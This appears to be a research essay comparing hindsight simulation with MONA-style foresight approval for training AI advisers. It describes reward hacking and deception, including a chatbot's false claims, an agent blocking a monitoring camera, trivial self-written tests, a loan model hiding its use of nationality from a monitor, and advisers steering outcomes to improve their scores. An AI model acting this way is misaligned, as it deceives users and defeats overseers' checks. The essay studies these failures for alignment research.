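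The second result partly reflects how the conversations were selected, because regret was often one of the signs used to identify them. The first is more informative. In one group of about 50 cases, users had come to believe conspiracy theories and other distorted accounts of reality. Some ended relationships or lost money, but most went on believing. These cases were very rare, and Sharma and colleagues could see only what users said within a single conversation. Still, the cases show that people can suffer bad consequences without blaming the advice.

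Simulated hindsight has an advantage here because developers can choose whose values and beliefs the rater uses. In Liang and colleagues' shop, the prompt for comparing stores repeats the customer's original requirement. If a chatbot persuaded a customer that resolution didn't matter, the rater would still have a reason to mark down the 4K television. This protection fails if the conversation persuades the rater too. Developers should also simulate customers who are easy to influence, since Williams and Carroll found that models can learn to manipulate only those users.

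Scoring an assistant by a person's original values creates other problems. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot scored by his original values would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. This scoring can also leave an incentive to change people. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. Scoring by his original ambition rewards an assistant for pushing him into poetry and keeping him there.

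Carroll and colleagues' own proposal allows influence only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no AI. In symbols, a policy π must satisfy

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ

where θ stands for one possible set of the person's values and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. Suppose a shopper who wanted 8K would have bought nothing without advice, but the chatbot talks them into a 4K set. By their original values the purchase is worth −1, which is less than 0, so the rule forbids it even if the shopper is now delighted. The rule can be too strict, however. Some versions of a person may object to almost any change, and then the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

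*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, which it represents as probabilities over choices. One limit, δ_max, applies to the change in each step, and another, B, to the total change over a period. These limits would permit gradual learning, but applying them requires a good measure of what people want and of how their wants would have changed anyway. The limits also apply equally to good and bad changes, so an adviser could use its whole allowance on whichever change raised its ratings most.

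For shopping, the simplest remedy is probably the best one, which is to record what the customer wants before the conversation and let them revise it explicitly. This works less well for therapy or education, where changing what people want is often part of the purpose.

### Harm after the simulation ends

Theorem 1 limits how much events after the end of a simulation can distort the ratings, but the limit is loose for short simulations. An adviser can therefore still earn good ratings by recommending choices that go wrong after the simulation ends.

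Suppose a simulation covers one year. One loan costs $100 a month for two years. Another costs $50 a month in the first year and $200 a month in the second. After one year the second loan looks $600 cheaper, but over two years it costs $600 more. A rater who has read about the increase can allow for it, so the adviser does best by not mentioning it.

Simulating the second year would solve this case, but longer simulations don't always reduce the incentive to mislead. Carroll and colleagues compare Bob's conversion with clickbait, which attracts users immediately but makes them trust later recommendations less. A system that plans only one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can account for the lost trust. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon has the opposite effect in Bob's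 case, because when each step is judged by his current values, conversion is worthwhile only over a longer period. A longer simulation also leaves more room for multi-step reward hacking.

Another remedy, which takes fewer resources, is to show the rater what remains unsettled when the simulation stops. For the loans, showing the outstanding payments would be enough. The world model should get these from the contract rather than from the adviser, who could misdescribe them.

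Developers could also vary the stopping point so that an adviser can't count on any date falling after the simulation ends. If each simulation continues after every step with probability γ, it reaches step t with probability γᵗ. The undiscounted sum of rewards then equals, on average, the discounted sum that defines the user's utility. With γ at 0.99 a month, about 89% of simulations would reach the loan's higher payments. But because the stopping point is random, the rater would again need to see an average of several simulations.

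Neither remedy makes it practical to simulate every consequence of advice about, say, a pension, which may take 40 years to pay out. The rater would still depend on a forecast for the later years. That forecast should come from the simulator, because using the adviser's own forecast would again reward it for overpromising.

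## Whether judging by simulated outcomes makes an agent seek outcomes

The failures described so far happen within a single piece of advice. When an AI system takes many actions in a row, rewarding it for good results may also teach it to produce those results in ways that nobody approved or understood. Researchers had been debating for about a decade whether to judge an AI's actions or their results when Liang and colleagues proposed hindsight simulation.

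### Agents that act on approval

In 2014, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents as an alternative to agents that pursue goals. In *Approval directed agents*, a post on Arbital, he imagines an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to rate anything, because Arthur predicts his ratings.

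This limits what Arthur can achieve. In chess, he picks the move that Hugh would think best, even if another move is better. Christiano expects Arthur's decisions to be only as good as the weaker of him and Hugh can make them. To raise that limit, Christiano would give Hugh extra resources for rating an action, including powerful computers, many assistants, a very long time and "the benefit of hindsight". With hindsight, Hugh would rate actions much as the rater does in hindsight simulation.

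Christiano accepts the limit because he thinks mistakes would do less damage. If Hugh doesn't care much and rates actions superficially, Arthur does half-hearted work, and Hugh will probably notice. An agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the problem, since Hugh would correct it.

Acting on approval also differs from trying to receive a high rating. Christiano illustrates this with an action X that makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, and an action Y that Hugh always rates 0.1 above X. Suppose Hugh would normally give X 0.5 and Y 0.6. An agent that wants to receive the highest rating does X, which earns 0.7. Arthur, who acts on approval, does Y, because Hugh rates Y above X whether or not his ratings are inflated.

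Standard training uses the rating an answer actually receives, so it would reward X. The shopping chatbot's false "yes" earns a high foresight rating in a similar way, by changing what the rater believes. Training on approval therefore doesn't automatically produce an approval-directed agent in Christiano's sense.

Even Arthur can choose badly if Hugh misuses hindsight. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he thinks Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the others, Arthur expects 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying off the bridge, so he crosses. The speculative savings plan won most of its comparisons for the same reason. Christiano suggests that Hugh give a low rating to any risky crossing, or rate a collapse so badly that it outweighs the small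 loss from staying off the bridge.

### Why results can reward plans that nobody understands

In a later online discussion, Christiano and Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, distinguished approval-directed agents whose overseers have hindsight from those whose overseers don't. Dai had understood the original proposal to mean that Hugh approves of an action only if he can foresee its good consequences himself. Christiano replied that such an overseer wastes some of the agent's knowledge. An agent trained on a lot of data may have learned that an action works even though the reason it works is very hard to discover. If Hugh never rewards such actions, the agent has no reason to use what it has learned, and it will be less competitive than agents trained on results.

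Rewarding results solves this problem but creates another. Christiano gives the example of someone who wants an AI to protect them from attack and rewards it whenever no attack seems to have happened. The AI can earn the reward by preventing attacks or by hiding them.

Suppose the AI can try 100 defences that its owner doesn't understand. One stops the attacks, four only stop the alarm from detecting them, and the rest do nothing. The owner sees a quiet alarm in five cases and rewards all five. An owner who rewards only what they understand would reject all 100, which would lose the one good defence but would not train the AI to disable alarms.

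In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use Go to show when rewarding results is safe. In a match against the champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A training method that scored each move by expert forecasts would have discouraged that move. Rewarding the result worked because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the measure of success has flaws, the overseer may be unable to tell whether a strange plan with a high score is brilliant or exploits a flaw.

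Christiano also conceded that doing without hindsight doesn't remove the risk completely. Overseers often expect an action to work because similar actions have worked before, and he thought this reasoning too useful to give up. But if the earlier successes were false, overseers will make the same error in their forecasts. Dai pointed out that people can make this mistake without any AI. Someone with an unreliable attack detector might try several defences, happen on one that fools the detector, and keep using it.

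A foresight rating can thus reflect past results. The agent can't change those results with its current action, but it can influence an outcome that the rater hasn't seen yet.

### Three routes from advice to a rating

An adviser has an outcome incentive, a reward for bringing about later states of the world, only if those states affect its rating. The possible routes are as follows:

| What the rater sees | How advice affects the rating | What training leads the adviser to influence |
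|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | Advice → rater's beliefs → rating | What the rater expects to happen |
| The conversation and a simulated outcome | Advice → stand-in user's decision → simulated events → rating; also advice → rater's beliefs → rating | The decision, the simulated events that follow from it, and the rater's impression |
| The conversation and a real outcome | Advice → real user's decision → real events → rating; also advice → rater's beliefs → rating | The real decision, the real events, how people record them, and the rater's impression |

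A foresight rating comes before the purchase, so the purchase can't affect it. Training therefore rewards the adviser for making the rater optimistic, but not for making the customer buy a particular television.

Simulated hindsight adds a reason for the adviser to influence what the user buys. If buying the $1,438 set leads to a better simulated outcome than buying the $1,010 set, the adviser gains by steering the stand-in user towards it. Liang and colleagues want this effect. It is compatible with their claim that the adviser has no incentive to distort the simulated facts, because the adviser can influence which television the user buys without being able to change whether a television has 8K resolution.

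Training on real outcomes gives an agent many more ways to earn reward. Suppose a company counts a television sale as a success if the customer doesn't return the television within 30 days. An adviser can succeed by recommending good televisions or by making returns sound difficult. If the simulator doesn't model returns, training in simulation can't reward the adviser for discouraging them.

After training, the adviser talks to real customers and probably uses whatever methods worked on the stand-in user, including pressure if that worked.

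### How MONA limits planning

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a method for training agents on long tasks without rewarding them for results. MONA trains the agent at each step only on that step's reward, which includes the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later.

They define a step as a stretch of behaviour that ends when the agent receives a reward or a response it could react to. Reward hacking is single-step if one action is enough and multi-step if it takes at least two.

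At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + the expected value of Σ γ^(j−i) r(sⱼ, aⱼ) over all later steps j

Here sᵢ is the current state, aᵢ is the action and r is the reward. The sum is what makes planning pay, because an early action can earn nothing now and a great deal later. MONA drops the sum and favours the action that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

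where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval reward. The overseer sets rᴬ by estimating how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still take steps that pay off much later, but only if the overseer can see why they might.

The difference shows in Camera Dropbox, a simple game in which an agent on a grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, each step subtracts 0.01, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes. Suppose the intended route takes 10 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 25. The intended route scores 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and the blocking route scores 2 − 0.25 = 1.75, so ordinary training favours blocking the camera.

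For MONA, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval from how valuable each position would be to an agent that plays as intended. If a detour to the camera leaves such an agent four steps further from finishing, approval falls by 0.04. The calculation doesn't count the second box. In their experiments, the MONA agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone.

They also tried training that counted rewards several steps ahead. As the number of steps, or horizon, grew, the agent went from failing at the task to playing as intended, and then to blocking the camera. When they added errors to the overseer's forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but with at least one horizon it still played well without blocking the camera.

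In a more realistic experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same reward for each step and differed only in that ordinary training also credited the test-writing step for the later success of the code.

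### What the theorem shows

Farquhar and colleagues formalise this with the idea of a control incentive. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could earn more by setting that thing directly. In their Theorem 3.1, an agent choosing action aᵢ under ordinary reinforcement learning has control incentives over the current state and reward and all later states and rewards. Under MONA, it has them only over the current state sᵢ, the immediate reward rᴵ and the approval reward rᴬ.

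The proof traces paths in a causal diagram. In MONA, no path leads from a later state to the quantity that training maximises at step i, so an agent could not increase that quantity by choosing the later state.

The result depends on how the overseer decides rᴬ. If the overseer sets rᴬ after seeing the next state, an arrow runs from that state to the reward, and the control incentive returns. The researchers therefore require that approval not depend on directly observing what the action led to. Hindsight ratings break this requirement by design, at least within the simulation.

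The theorem also does not remove the agent's incentive to influence rᴬ. Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA agent may gain by making a human rater think an action will turn out well. This is the same reward for overpromising that led Liang and colleagues to propose hindsight.

The theorem shows only that training at one step doesn't reward setting up a later hack. The trained model may still have acquired that tendency in some other way. Farquhar and colleagues mention a model whose developers gave it a "character" that pursues reward hacks anyway.

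### When a frozen model's decision replaced the forecast

In the experiment most relevant to hindsight simulation, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite.

The researchers built the data so that a model would score higher by breaking the rule. The "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. A model that followed the rule therefore couldn't get close to a perfect score.

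Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. To find out why, the researchers changed the nationality in each application but not the correct answer. The model's score fell sharply, so nationality was influencing its decisions even though the rewritten text didn't mention it. With MONA, the same change made almost no difference, and the model scored about as well as the rule allowed.

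In another version, the researchers kept MONA's short-sighted training but replaced the rater model's forecast of how useful a rewritten application would be with an actual loan decision. A frozen model, one that training no longer changed, read the application and made the decision, and the score of that decision became the approval for the rewrite. The model being trained learned to write in a way that again let the forbidden information, nationality, influence the loan decision.

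Freezing the decision-maker removes one danger, since the agent can't coordinate with a future version of itself that is learning the same strategy. But a frozen model still responds to its input, and the agent can learn those responses.

Hindsight simulation has the same structure:

| | Loan experiment | Television shop |
|---|---|---|
| Who is being trained | The model that rewrites applications | The chatbot |
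| Who makes the decision | A frozen model | A stand-in user |
| What earns the reward | A decision that matches labels tied to nationality | A conversation and purchase that satisfy the rater |
| What the designers want to influence the decision | Facts other than nationality | Accurate facts about the products |

In both cases, training rewards whatever wording leads a fixed decision-maker to a decision that scores well. The main difference is that the loan task's designers deliberately chose a score that conflicted with their rule. In the shop, the designers want good purchases and the score rewards them, so wording that leads to one is usually good advice.

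The loan result therefore doesn't imply that a hindsight-trained shop chatbot will misbehave in the same way, but it does show that a fixed stand-in user offers no protection when the outcome score leaves something out. Suppose a bank trained an adviser on simulated loan repayments and forbade it to use nationality. If nationality helped to predict repayment in the simulation, hindsight ratings would reward the adviser for letting nationality influence customers' choices, as long as the rater didn't notice.

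In one run of the loan experiments, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. Under ordinary training, the model still avoided mentioning nationality and still used it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention it before training. The monitor's approval evidently mattered little here, and MONA's benefit came mainly from not crediting the rewrite for the later decision.

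### From forecast to real outcome

Farquhar and colleagues arrange ways of setting approval on a scale, from those that depend least on what the agent achieves to those that depend on it most. They expect safety to decrease roughly in this order:

| How the overseer sets approval | What this would mean for an adviser |
|---|---|
| 1. Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The rater approves of advice that would help them carry out their own plan |
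| 2. Predicts how useful the action will be | The rater reads the advice and forecasts its value |
| 3. Asks a more powerful predictor | A research team or prediction market forecasts its value |
| 4. Finishes the task themselves in a simulator | The rater follows the advice in a simulation and scores the result |
| 5. Lets the AI finish the task in a simulator | The adviser keeps acting in the simulation, and the rater scores the result |
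| 6. Lets the AI finish the task in the real world | The rater waits for the real result |

Ordinary foresight ratings belong at level 2, as do MONA's main experiments. Hindsight simulation fits best at level 4, because the adviser gives its advice and then someone else acts in a simulation. In the main shop experiments, Liang and colleagues used the same model as the stand-in user and the rater, so the overseer itself finished the task.

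The placement doesn't change when the adviser's own small model simulates the outcome, because that model only predicts what follows from the purchase. Level 5 would require the adviser to choose further actions in the simulation, for example by answering the customer's questions after the television arrives.

At level 4, training can't reward a hack that the overseer would almost never complete, but it can reward one that the overseer might complete without realising. The agent then gains by nudging the overseer towards completing it. The frozen model in the loan experiment completed a hack in this way.

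Even level 3 carries some of this risk. Farquhar and colleagues imagine traders in a prediction market who notice that a rewritten loan application still reveals nationality. The traders correctly predict a high score but have no reason to explain why, and the overseer approves the rewrite without understanding it. As forecasts improve, judging by foresight therefore becomes more like judging by hindsight, because an accurate enough forecast of a flawed score rewards the same behaviour as the score itself.

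The scale is a set of arguments about incentives, supported by a few experiments. Farquhar and colleagues tested approval at levels 2 and 4 in the loan task and left the rest of the scale for others to study in a realistic setting. The gap between one level and the next may also depend on the task. It is small in the shop, where the product table already contains the outcome.

### Which rating is safer?

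Farquhar and colleagues discuss the shop method and describe the problem it addresses, sycophancy, as single-step reward hacking. They present their loan result as a concrete example of hindsight feedback failing. For future superhuman models, they think it will be safer to rely on foresight and deal with single-step hacking by other means. They suggest scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone.

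They argue on practical grounds that people can usually detect a bad action more easily than a bad plan spread over many actions that each look harmless. Developers can also make steps smaller until the overseer can evaluate each one accurately.

The shop is a difficult case for this argument because the rater could read the whole conversation but didn't know the television's resolution, and dividing the conversation into smaller pieces wouldn't have revealed it. Foresight is safe only if the overseer can get the relevant facts some other way. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't solve sycophancy by itself.

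MONA keeps an agent from learning harmful strategies that its overseer doesn't understand, but it also keeps the agent from learning excellent ones. In January 2025, the MONA paper advised against using the method for current systems, on the view that developers could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking. It made an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable.

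The experiments described earlier clearly support using hindsight for a shopping chatbot. For an agent that acts over weeks, the only direct comparison of the two kinds of approval is the loan experiment, which had only two steps and favoured foresight.

### Ngo's case against short-sighted training

In 2020, the researcher Richard Ngo argued that judging actions by predicted consequences makes training much harder without making it clearly safer.

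To train AlphaGo by approval alone, for example, the supervisors would have had to understand the advantages of each move before the program learned to play it. Ngo thought this would have delayed the program by years or decades.

He also showed that short-sighted training can lead to exactly the same behaviour as long-sighted training. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s, and let s′ be the next state. Now define the reward

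R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · (the highest approval available in s′)

An agent that maximises the discounted sum of R over time makes the same choices as one that maximises M at every step. Suppose γ is 0.9, an action earns approval of 0.8, and the best approval available next is 0.5. R is 0.8 − 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.35. If the agent goes on to act optimally, the next state is worth 0.5, so the action is worth 0.35 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.8, which is the original approval. An agent that needs to think far ahead to earn R may also need to do so to predict M.

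Ngo's objection about manipulation applies most directly to hindsight. Suppose an agent takes several actions that together persuade the supervisor that the final state is wonderful. A supervisor who looks at the whole sequence before rating will approve of every action in it. The agent may plan only one step ahead, but the supervisor has rewarded the earlier steps for the final state, as ordinary reinforcement learning would have done.

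He thought supervisors without hindsight could face the same problem. For example, an AI might write a novel one paragraph at a time and plan to include propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor must predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough to show whether the novel will sell, it may also be detailed enough for the propaganda to work on the supervisor. With less detailed predictions, the supervisor may be unable to train an AI for tasks that depend on details, such as building a rocket.

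Rohin Shah, later senior author on *MONA*, agreed that short-sighted training needn't produce short-sighted thinking. He also agreed that forecasting is a real burden if people could specify rewards correctly, but he argued that they usually can't, and that mistakes in approval are less dangerous than mistakes in rewards. In a well-known case, an AI in a boat-racing game earned points by driving in circles instead of finishing the race. A person judging each action would not have approved of going in circles, even if they hadn't foreseen the problem.

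Shah also expected overseers to be more capable than the agents they train, because they could use AI assistance and take more time over each judgement. Ngo was less confident. He thought a supervisor training a competitive agent would mostly predict and evaluate outcomes, in which case looking at the actual outcomes would be more accurate.

The later MONA experiments answer part of this. Ngo's equivalence depends on subtracting the next state's approval from the reward, which exactly cancels the benefit of reaching a state with high approval. Developers don't normally make that correction. In the programming task, both methods used the same uncorrected step rewards, and the model learned to write easy tests only under ordinary training. Short-sighted training can therefore matter in practice when the rewards have flaws.

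However, the equivalence shows that training one step at a time isn't enough for safety. The source of the approval also matters. The loan experiment supports this, because MONA failed there once results determined the approval.

Ngo saw some promise in an intermediate approach, in which the supervisor sees the whole sequence and then rates each action separately. He thought it would recover some of the accuracy lost by forecasting but would be more open to manipulation. Hindsight simulation is similar, but uses a simulated sequence instead of a real one.

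### Later work on approval

In an online discussion of MONA after its release, one reader asked whether an agent that uses a computer would learn to impress its judges without getting anything done. Shah thought a weak agent would more likely be inefficient than useless. For example, if an overseer wrongly approves of opening a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table, they can approve of going back at the next step. He also recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each click, because this seemed safe and would prevent many simple mistakes. So even a leading advocate of foresight approval would allow a little hindsight about real events.

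Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined what happens when a trained model replaces the overseer. The baseline came from data released with the original experiments. After ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of games and played as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

Heath then trained two classifiers on examples of play. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval reward was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it played as intended in only 11.9% of games and mostly failed at the task.

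The absence of hacking in that run is weak evidence for safety, because the run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original neural-network experiments. An agent that has hardly learned to push one box into the hole has had little chance to discover that blocking the camera lets it push in two. Heath also attributes the poor play to too little training and describes the runs as a small pilot.

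The design also illustrates Christiano's concession about forecasts based on past results. The classifiers predict before the action has had any effect, so the agent can't earn approval by changing what happens next. But the classifiers were trained on earlier games that someone had sorted into intended play and hacks. If the sorting had missed a kind of hack, the classifiers would have learned to approve of it. MONA's main attraction is that it can work when nobody can recognise the hack, and this version partly loses that advantage.

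*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) returns to the agent that Christiano originally wanted and separates two parts of his programme. One is the intuition that people could build an AI that does only what its supervisors would want, and so doesn't lie to them. The other is his proposed way to train it, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), in which a fast model repeatedly learns from a slower, AI-assisted overseer. Someone can doubt IDA and still find the intuition plausible.

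### One answer or many steps

If an adviser gives one answer and the customer then decides, MONA has no later steps to ignore. It trains the adviser on the rating of that answer, so if the rating is a forecast, MONA is the same as ordinary training on foresight ratings. It would therefore not prevent the false claims that such training produced in the shop.

Hindsight gives the chatbot a narrow incentive to influence outcomes in this setting. It can affect the outcome only by influencing one decision, and it can't act afterwards. It may still mislead the customer to steer that decision, but it can't use this answer to prepare a trick for a later one.

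Real advice often falls between these cases. A single reply is a natural step for MONA, but Liang and colleagues had their raters compare whole conversations. An adviser could win a customer's trust over several replies and then use it to push a recommendation. Rating the whole conversation rewards the early replies for the final sale, with or without hindsight. Under MONA, the reward for each reply would depend only on the overseer's judgment of it at the time.

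The gap between the methods grows when the adviser keeps working for the same person. Suppose an AI assistant writes down what a customer wants and, a month later, buys a television for them. A rater checks the purchase against the written list. If the assistant leaves out that the customer wants 8K, almost any television will pass. The assistant needs both steps to earn the reward, because writing a vague list doesn't get a television bought, and an unsuitable television would fail a complete list. This is the same kind of hack as writing easy tests and then code that passes them.

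Hindsight ratings for the whole month would reward the vague list. Under MONA, the list's reward would be only the overseer's forecast of its usefulness, so an overseer who knew that the customer wanted 8K would rate it lower. Simulating the purchase with a stand-in user might not help, because the omission would still earn a good rating if the stand-in user shopped from the vague list and the rater checked the purchase against that list.

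Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture complex, multi-stage processes. They suggest simulations that adapt over time to the user's interactions. If those interactions include further conversations with the adviser, the adviser's later answers become part of the simulated outcome. The method then moves from level 4 of the scale to level 5. At that level, a perfect simulator would create much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. The shop experiments can't show how an adviser would behave under those incentives, because the adviser's part always ended before the customer bought anything.

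## Ways to penalise false promises without rewarding results

Raters with hindsight catch false promises because they see what followed from an agent's advice, but they can also reward the agent for steering events. Developers could instead help raters check advice before its results are known, score the agent's claims directly, or use past results only to train the rater.

### Helping raters check the advice

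Suppose a fact check exposes a fraction c of a shopping chatbot's false claims. In the earlier example, an undetected false "yes" scores 0.8, while an honest "no" scores 0. If raters also give exposed lies a 0, lying still scores higher on average than honesty. To remove the incentive to lie, they must score exposed lies at least 0.8(1 − c)/c below an honest "no". This penalty is 0.8 if the check exposes half of the lies and about 0.09 if it exposes nine in ten.

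How the check presents its findings also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, focusing on 280 sentences an AI fact-checker was unsure about. People working alone judged 69.3% correctly, compared with 73.3% for people who saw the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the verdict was right, but made them less accurate than people working alone when it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments, as in a one-round debate, did not help.

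In a later round, the same pool of raters had become much better at the task without help, and the quotations no longer made a detectable difference. Showing the fact-checker's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now reduced their accuracy.

Besides checking sentences, a critic can point out what the adviser left out. In the dishwasher example, a critic with the product table could have told the rater about the $770 model. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested critics on programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers compared this with a set-up in which the proposer defended its answer unopposed.

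The critic helped in three of the five model pairings, where judges approved incorrect answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct answers about as often as before. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked less when it had a critique to read. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

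People may gain more from debate than weak models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 human judges, who chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so the debate mostly undid mistaken beliefs and left people only slightly better than chance.

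Accuracy did not improve when a single copy argued for one side, a setup closer to that of a shopper with a chatbot. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

None of these experiments trained an adviser against the raters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one on mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with a weaker, frozen model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the trained model learned to make wrong answers convincing, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the model also learned to criticise solutions, and the critic earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost.

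With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but accuracy also held up as training continued, which matters in tasks with no answer key because developers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors.

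Mathematical answers, program bugs and facts about technology are already settled when the rater sees them. A critic can show that a television lacks 8K resolution, but it can only argue about whether a course will lead to a job. Training would still reward the adviser for promises that the critic can't refute.

### Scoring the claims themselves

Developers can bypass the rater's impression by asking the adviser for a probability and scoring it once the answer is known. The Brier score measures the loss as

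(r − y)²

where r is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if not. If the adviser believes the claim with probability p, its expected loss is

p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The adviser can't reduce the first term by changing its answer, and the second term is zero only when it says what it believes. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, which means that an honest answer gets the best expected score.

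Suppose a chatbot assigns a 40% probability to a television having 8K. If it reports 40%, its expected loss is 0.4 · 0.6² + 0.6 · 0.4² = 0.24. If it reports 90%, its expected loss is 0.4 · 0.1² + 0.6 · 0.9² = 0.49.

Researchers already train forecasting models this way. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model whose reward was the negative Brier score. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, giving it only information from before each outcome. On 965 new questions, training with the Brier score cut the average Brier loss from 0.186 to 0.165. Always predicting 28.5%, the overall frequency of "yes", would have given a loss of 0.204.

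The model also became better calibrated. The average gap between its probabilities and how often events happened fell from 0.110 to 0.057. Of four other proper scoring rules, the logarithmic score reduced the gap to 0.043, but one that puts most weight on probabilities near 50% reduced it only to 0.095. All five rules make honesty optimal in theory, so that property alone doesn't determine how honest a model becomes after limited training.

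An accurate forecaster isn't necessarily a useful adviser, since it could stick to obvious claims. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reward, designed by Damani and colleagues, that also pays for a correct answer:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. If a model's answer is correct with probability p and it states that probability honestly, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². If a correct answer is a television that meets the customer's requirement, the chatbot gets a higher expected reward by recommending the set most likely to meet it and stating its confidence honestly.

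If developers add such a score to ordinary customer ratings, the chatbot can still gain by exaggerating unless the score has enough weight. Suppose the chatbot believes the chance is 40% and the shopper trusts whatever it says. Saying 90% raises the foresight rating by 0.8 and the expected loss by 0.25, so the Brier score must count at least 3.2 times as much as the rating to prevent the lie. Saying 60% raises the rating by 0.2, because the shopper now slightly prefers to buy. But it raises the expected loss by only 0.04, so preventing this smaller lie takes a weight of at least 5. Small exaggerations are the hardest to deter, even though they can be enough to cause a bad purchase.

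The score also covers only the checkable claims a chatbot makes. If the chatbot praises the screen but never mentions its resolution, there is nothing to score. Developers therefore need to choose the questions and penalise the chatbot for not answering them.

### When a forecaster can change the event

Under a proper scoring rule, honesty is the best strategy only if the forecast doesn't affect what happens. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains that these rules give honest forecasters better expected scores when events are more predictable. A forecaster who can influence events therefore gains by making them more predictable.

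Suppose a student has a 40% chance of finishing a course. An adviser that honestly reports 40% has an expected Brier loss of 0.24. If it discourages the student until the chance falls to 10%, and then honestly reports 10%, its expected loss falls to 0.09. Helping the student until the chance reaches 90% would give the same loss, so the score doesn't favour success over failure, and discouraging the student may be easier.

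This can't happen with a television's resolution, which the adviser can't change, and it couldn't happen in Turtel and colleagues' training, because the events were already over. But Hudson warns that a model trained only on past events might still learn to prefer forecasts that score well, and act on that preference once it can influence what it predicts.

### When advice decides which outcome anyone sees

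An adviser can also affect its score by choosing which claims get tested. Hudson recounts an example by Othman and Sandholm that can be restated with two courses. The first gives a student a 50% chance of a job and the second 25%. The student takes whichever course the adviser rates higher, so nobody learns how the other would have turned out.

If the adviser reports both chances honestly, the student takes the first course, and the adviser's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it falsely puts the first course at 20%, the student takes the second, where an honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.1875. The adviser therefore expects a better score for giving worse advice, and its false forecast is never tested. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can avoid this problem when a single adviser informs a decision-maker who always picks the option that looks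 best.

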